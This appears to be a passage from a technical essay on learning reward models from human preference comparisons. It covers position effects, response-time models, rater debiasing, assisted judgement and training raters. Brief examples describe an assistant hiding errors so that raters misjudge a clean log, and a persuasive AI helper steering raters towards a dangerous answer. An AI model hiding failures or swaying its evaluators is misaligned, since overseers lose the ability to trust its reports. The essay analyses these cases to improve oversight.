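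Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Ruling it out would require measuring both true quality and the other suspect features in the trained language model's answers.

### What would count against the identifiability argument?

Xing's proof that comparisons alone can't separate reward from attention and defaults is algebraic, so experiments can't refute it. They could still show that the problem rarely matters in practice.

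A direct test would use pairs on which most raters reliably prefer the worse answer. Researchers would train larger reward models on more labels from the same raters, without giving the raters better tools or the models any verified answers. They would then check whether the learned reward on those pairs moved closer to an outside standard. They would also have to rule out that any improvement came from what the network had learned about the right answers in pretraining, rather than from the comparisons.

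None of the studies above does this. *WorldPM* comes closest, because it uses ordinary votes and outside standards, but it doesn't test the model on questions that most voters got wrong. Liu and colleagues changed how people produced the labels, and the debiasing methods add assumptions about which features matter. The cycle test on Arena votes could detect departures from Bradley–Terry, but it had no verified measure of quality to compare the votes with.

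Weaker evidence could also make the argument less pressing in particular fields. If researchers found that the majority of raters in a field almost always agreed with verified answers, developers could trust the comparisons there to show which answer is better, though not how much better. Forum votes on code and maths may come close to this, but developers can often check those answers automatically and so have less need of a learned reward.

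## What other information would make the reward identifiable?

Ordinary comparisons can't separate the reward from annotators' attention and defaults, so developers need to add information that does. They can change one of these factors while holding the others fixed, for example by swapping the order of two answers or giving annotators time to check them. They can also record more than the choice, such as how long it took and who made it. All of these methods rely on assumptions about people, but some are much easier to defend than those of the Bradley–Terry model.

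### Swapping the order

Position is the easiest default to remove. Suppose coming first adds s to the log odds that people choose an answer. The log odds of choosing A are βΔ + s when A comes first and βΔ − s when it comes second. Their average is βΔ, and half their difference is s. If 65% of people choose A when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the log odds are 0.62 and −0.20, so βΔ is 0.21 and s is 0.41.

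Developers need to record the order in which the answers are shown as well as randomise it. If 95% of people choose A when it is shown first and 50% choose it when it is shown second, the average of the log odds is 1.47, which corresponds to a share of 81%. Pooling the votes gives 72.5%, or log odds of 0.97, which still favours the right answer but understates the difference.

The calculation assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders. If people read the first answer carefully and skim the second, β may also depend on the order. The average is then Δ times the average of the two values of β, so its sign is still correct.

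Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a default that depends on their content, such as a preference for neat formatting, because the formatting moves with the answer. In the earlier example, 38% of people chose a plain correct answer over a neatly formatted wrong one. With a position effect of 0.3, the log odds of choosing the correct answer would be −0.2 in one order and −0.8 in the other. Their average is −0.5, which again corresponds to 38%. Swapping doesn't reveal β either. For the two drug answers, an average of 0.08 could still come from a gap of 0.08 or a gap of 4, depending on β.

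### Timing the choice

People usually decide faster when one option seems clearly better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this pattern to infer preferences that choices alone can't establish. The paper assumes that a person's sense of how much better x is than y, written v here, varies between occasions. The person picks x whenever v is positive, and the underlying preference is the average of v.

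Without assumptions about how v varies, we can't infer anything about that average, even from a clear majority for one option. In their example, one option pays 1 for certain and the other has a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates, and they take the certain payment 60% of the time. Yet the gamble has the higher average utility, because when the person favours it, they can favour it strongly.

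Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption that a larger v, in either direction, leads to a faster choice. They prove that x is then at least as good as y if, for every time t,

P(choose x by time t) ≥ P(choose y by time t).

To see why, note that the choices made by time t are those in which v was larger than some threshold c in one direction or the other. The condition therefore means that v is at least as likely to lie above c as below −c, whatever c is. The average of v equals

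∫ [P(v > c) − P(v < −c)] dc,

with c running from zero to infinity, so it can't be negative. A developer doesn't need to know how speed depends on v, only that larger values lead to faster choices. A constant reading time makes no difference either, since it delays both choices equally.

In the gamble example, the fastest choices are all for the gamble, but most choices overall are for the certain payment. The condition fails for both options, so the test is inconclusive. Someone who assumed that v varied symmetrically would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

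However, on a single pair the test can only confirm the majority choice or be inconclusive, because as t grows the condition requires that x receive at least half of all choices. With several pairs, response times can also show that a majority is wrong. If majorities favour x over y, y over z and z over x, and response times confirm two of these preferences, the third majority must be wrong.

The test also fails when people have a persistent default. The proof assumes that the variation in v is noise that averages out, but a familiar format pulls people in the same direction every time, so its effect stays in the average. In the drug comparison where 47% chose the safer answer, response times would confirm the preference for the dangerous one if the variation were symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, with symmetric variation, their condition always holds for the option with the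 higher average, and here the average includes the default.

With symmetric variation, response times can also rank options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose x beats z 75% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time. For each pair, the relevant response time is the one at percentile (1 − p)/p among choices of the winner, where p is the winner's share. This is the 33rd percentile for x and the 67th for y. If the time is shorter for x, then x is better than z by more than y is, so x is better than y. This inference requires the link between v and speed to be the same for both pairs, which is doubtful if one answer is much longer than another.

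### Slow because close, or slow because hidden?

Machine learning researchers usually assume a more specific account of response times, the drift-diffusion model. A person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier at a, and they choose A, or at −a, and they choose B. The drift μ is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards A. The model gives

P(A over B) = σ(2aμ) and mean time = a · tanh(aμ)/μ.

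In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) assume that the drift equals the reward gap and that everyone shares one reward function. If choosing A counts as 1, choosing B counts as −1 and the barrier is 1, the reward gap equals the average choice divided by the average response time. Using this formula in training also requires a network to predict how long each comparison takes. They design the loss so that small errors in that prediction barely affect the learned reward.

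Response times reduce the amount of data needed most when comparisons are lopsided. With a gap of 3, people choose A 99.8% of the time, so the labels are nearly all the same, but response times still carry information about the gap. For a single pair, the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply that labels alone would need about 34 times as much data to reach the same precision. The factor is 1.8 for a gap of 1 and almost exactly 1 for a gap of 0.1. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports the same pattern, with response times helping on strong preferences and adding little on weak ones. This is discouraging for hidden differences, which show up as weak preferences.

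Response times can expose some kinds of inattention but not others. In the table, the barrier and the drift vary separately, and 55% of people choose the better answer in every row.

| Situation | Reward gap | Drift | Barrier | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close answers, careful reader | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 seconds |
| Wider gap, hasty reader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 second |
| Large gap, careful reader who misses most of it | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 seconds |

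A hasty reader decides on little evidence. The choice share determines the product of barrier and drift, and the mean response time then determines the barrier, so a learner can work out that the gap is 0.1. But someone who reads carefully without knowing what to check accumulates evidence slowly, and their choices and response times have exactly the same distribution as those of a careful reader comparing two close answers. The wrong drug dose is probably such a case, since a reader without a reference book may study both answers at length and still miss the error.

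*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to a system that must adapt to a new type of person from a few examples. It proves that choice labels alone aren't enough for the system to adapt correctly to every unseen reward, but that choice labels with response times are. The proof assumes that several annotators share the same reward, that the barriers are fixed for everyone, and that the drift equals the reward gap. These assumptions exclude annotators who read hastily or miss the difference between the options.

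Xing is more hopeful because of the experiment with tilted bars, in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Each response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, so it would take at least about 30 response times to gain one bit.

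Xing concludes that response times let an annotation project tell a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to see. The experiment doesn't quite show this. As Xing acknowledges, the participants were judging angles rather than expressing preferences. They were also faster on larger differences because they could see them. A proper test would use large differences that most people miss, and the drift-diffusion model gives no reason to expect faster choices on those than on ties.

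The same experiment tracked where people looked. For a given difference between the bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. This is about the same increase as for one step of real quality, on a scale where the difference ran from −3 to 3. Gaze might therefore help measure defaults, but people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

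### Knowing who gave each label

A developer can't distinguish indifference from disagreement using pooled labels. If people choose A over B half the time overall, everyone may be undecided, or half the people may choose A 90% of the time while the other half choose B 90% of the time. Suppose each person judges the pair twice, far enough apart to forget their first answer, and the developer knows who gave each label. Undecided people will repeat their choice 50% of the time, while people with firm views will do so 82% of the time, so the developer can tell the two cases apart. A mistake that nobody notices will still look like indifference, because each person really is undecided.

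Knowing which rater gave each label can also reveal the relative sizes of reward gaps, as shown earlier, if raters differ only in one overall attention multiplier. Differences in raters' biases may help too. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes each answer by a set of hidden features, some genuine and some spurious, and lets each rater's reward depend on some of them. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and a confident tone, they share only accuracy and clarity.

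They prove that the shared features are recoverable if each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features and the answers and raters' weights vary enough. For the shared features to be the genuine ones, two further conditions must hold:

- Every rater's reward depends on all the genuine features.
- No spurious feature influences every rater.

Both conditions are hard to meet when raters have limited attention. If some raters never check doses, their choices don't depend on whether the dose is right, so the method discards dose accuracy because it isn't in the shared set. If every rater is drawn to confident answers, the method keeps confidence. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a spurious factor that everyone considers from a genuine one. It can therefore remove individual biases, but a bias common to all raters needs another remedy.

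The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than the word "debiasing" might suggest, because it recovers the genuine features only up to a reversible transformation and leaves their weights to be fitted afterwards. It models the data as each rater's reward plus noise, which is more informative than a choice between two answers.

Ng and colleagues offer another theorem for developers who can name and measure the spurious feature. If the feature is length, the method recovers the information in an answer that is statistically independent of length. This requires that changes in length visibly alter the distribution of every spurious aspect of the answers. Two different values of the measured feature can be enough. However, the method treats anything that depends on length as spurious. When answers are longer because they include more useful detail, it removes the amount of useful detail along with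 the padding. A reward model trained on what remains will ignore length, as intended, but it may also ignore something that people value on reflection.

### Raising attention on purpose

Developers can learn a great deal by having people judge the same pair under two conditions, once quickly and once with help. If the quick judgements have a multiplier of β₁ and the assisted ones β₂, the log odds are η + β₁Δ and η + β₂Δ. Subtracting gives

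(β₂ − β₁)Δ.

As long as the help raises attention and doesn't change the default, the default cancels out of this difference, and the sign of the difference shows which answer is better, even if nobody knows the default or either multiplier.

In the drug comparison with β₁ = 0.02, a gap of 4 and a default of −0.2, 47% of people choose the safer answer without help. If a reference book raises the multiplier to 0.5, the log odds rise from −0.12 to 1.8, and 86% choose it. Much weaker help would also reveal the better answer in principle. With β₂ = 0.04, only 49% choose the safer answer, so the majority is wrong both with and without this help, but the shift from 47% to 49% is in the right direction. Detecting a shift this small would take about 5,000 labels under each condition, whereas a few dozen would be enough with the reference book.

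The developer can't determine the size of the gap without also knowing how much attention rose. If attention rose by the same amount for several pairs, the developer can still work out the ratios between their gaps from the shifts in log odds.

The assumption about the default fails if the help is persuasive. Suppose an AI assistant raises the multiplier to 0.5 but also praises the familiar format, which moves the default from −0.2 to −2.5. The log odds then fall from −0.12 to −0.5, so comparing the two conditions points to the dangerous answer. A search engine or a test that runs the code is safer in this respect than an assistant that argues for a conclusion.

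Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means helping people evaluate work they couldn't judge well unaided. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. Xing's analysis suggests that such methods help insofar as they raise β on the comparisons that matter. Xing also recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety. In the Skywork experiment described earlier, labels from annotators who checked facts and ran code helped most, which is encouraging, although the experiment didn't measure β.

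### A small set judged with care

Careful evaluation is expensive, so a developer might apply it to a small part of the data and use the results to interpret the rest. Suppose every pair has one answer in a plain format and one in a familiar format, and experts measure the deliberative gap on two pairs. The plain answer is better by 1 in the first pair and by 3 in the second, and ordinary raters' log odds of choosing it are 0.3 and 1.1. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.4, which is the multiplier, and an intercept of −0.1, which is the default. If a third pair has log odds of 0.7, its gap must be 2.

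This works only if the multiplier and default are the same for the third pair. Experts may find arithmetic and spelling questions easiest to settle, but ordinary raters also judge those well, so a line fitted to those pairs will be misleading for questions about drug doses. Developers could let β depend on the topic or length of the answers, but they would then need careful judgements for each kind of pair.

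Careful judgements of randomly chosen pairs give a quite reliable estimate of how often the ordinary majority is wrong. If experts examine 200 such pairs and find that the majority is wrong on 20 of them, the error rate across the whole dataset is probably between 7% and 15%. The estimate is useful before training on the other labels, although it doesn't show which of them are wrong. It also doesn't correct for the experts' blind spots, because it treats their judgement as the deliberative reward.

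### Learning what raters believe

When raters see only part of what a system did, their choices depend on what they think happened in the rest. In the earlier software example, raters valued a log without errors at −0.6 if they thought there was a 90% chance that the computer was untouched and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. Even a learner who knew these beliefs couldn't tell from that value alone whether hidden failures were bad.

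A group with different beliefs can resolve the ambiguity. If other raters put the probability at 10%, they value the same log at −5.4. With a for the untouched computer and b for the hidden failure, the two groups give

0.9a + 0.1b = −0.6 and 0.1a + 0.9b = −5.4,

which has only one solution, the true values a = 0 and b = −6. (The scale comes from comparing the log with a visible failure, whose value is fixed at −5.)

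Developers could vary beliefs by giving some raters accurate information about how often the assistant hides errors. The groups must have the same reward, and the learner must know roughly what each group believes. Small mistakes about beliefs have a limited effect here. If the first group actually puts the probability at 80% while the learner assumes 90%, the estimates become −0.7 and −5.9. If the two groups' beliefs were nearly the same, the equations would be almost identical, and a similar mistake could change the estimates completely.

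### Testing a user for bias

An AI system that adapts to a user may have only a record of what the user does, with no raters to instruct. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such a system can tell if the user's view of events is biased. A simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from the outcomes. The system sees the picks but not the outcomes.

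Suppose the user mistakes 10% of successes for failures and 30% of failures for successes. Two options that really succeed 80% and 40% of the time will seem to succeed 78% and 54% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded 78% and 54% of the time would behave identically, if they started with the same beliefs and chose in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching can distinguish the two users. This matches the result for comparisons, except that different beliefs about the world take the place of different rewards.

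The system can do better by intervening if the bias depends on what the user already believes. People with confirmation bias discount results that contradict their expectations, so the system can have the user repeatedly pick an option they trust and make it fail each time. Suppose the user's initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen 18 successes and 2 failures. After 60 forced failures, an unbiased user puts the chance of success at 18/80, or 23%, and switches to another option. A user who perceived all 60 failures as successes puts it at 98% and keeps choosing the same option. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures identifies the biased user with any required reliability, provided the user is confident enough in the option at the start.

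The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. If a user overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, forced failures have the same effect on them as on an unbiased user. Even a successful test reveals only the user's type, so the system still has to infer the reward. Deliberately making a person's choices fail also has obvious drawbacks. Biechy and colleagues analyse a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices but still interferes with the results.

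### Training people to fit the human model

Developers can also leave the human model as it is and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the summed-reward and regret models described earlier. Participants learned a game in which a van earns and loses points, then compared short clips of its route. Some saw each clip's summed reward or regret, some learned to calculate it, and others only received a differently worded question. The question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the summed-reward model and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret model.

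The table compares each group with a control group. The last column reflects how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving.

| Method | Target model | Did choices move towards it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
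| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in another game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training in another game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the quantity is only a proof of concept, because computing it requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. The groups that saw it had about 40 people each, but the training groups had 10 and the rewording groups had 9, so the training and rewording results are tentative. Rewording also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random outcomes, where a question meant to steer people towards a third model moved them significantly towards the regret model.

 

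People who were trained in the same game to follow the summed-reward model made choices that fitted it much better, but the reward learned from those choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems in the summed-reward model itself. Getting people to follow a model of human choice removes misspecification, but it can't add information that the model's choice probabilities lack.

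Asking people more than one kind of question may supply some of the missing information. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing if people judge immediate outcomes, but buying the ticket was a mistake if they judge the quality of the decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of preference, since together they provide more information about the reward than either alone.

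A more basic worry is that training changes the preference developers want to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their reward. That is a reasonable description of what happens in the game, because the experimenters set the points and taught them to everyone. Essays and medical advice have no such scoring, so an instruction about how to judge them may also change what people count as good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

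For example, an instruction to ignore formatting removes a default if formatting has no deliberative value. If clear formatting helps readers follow a difficult answer, the same instruction removes part of the reward. The human model will fit the comparisons collected afterwards equally well in both cases.
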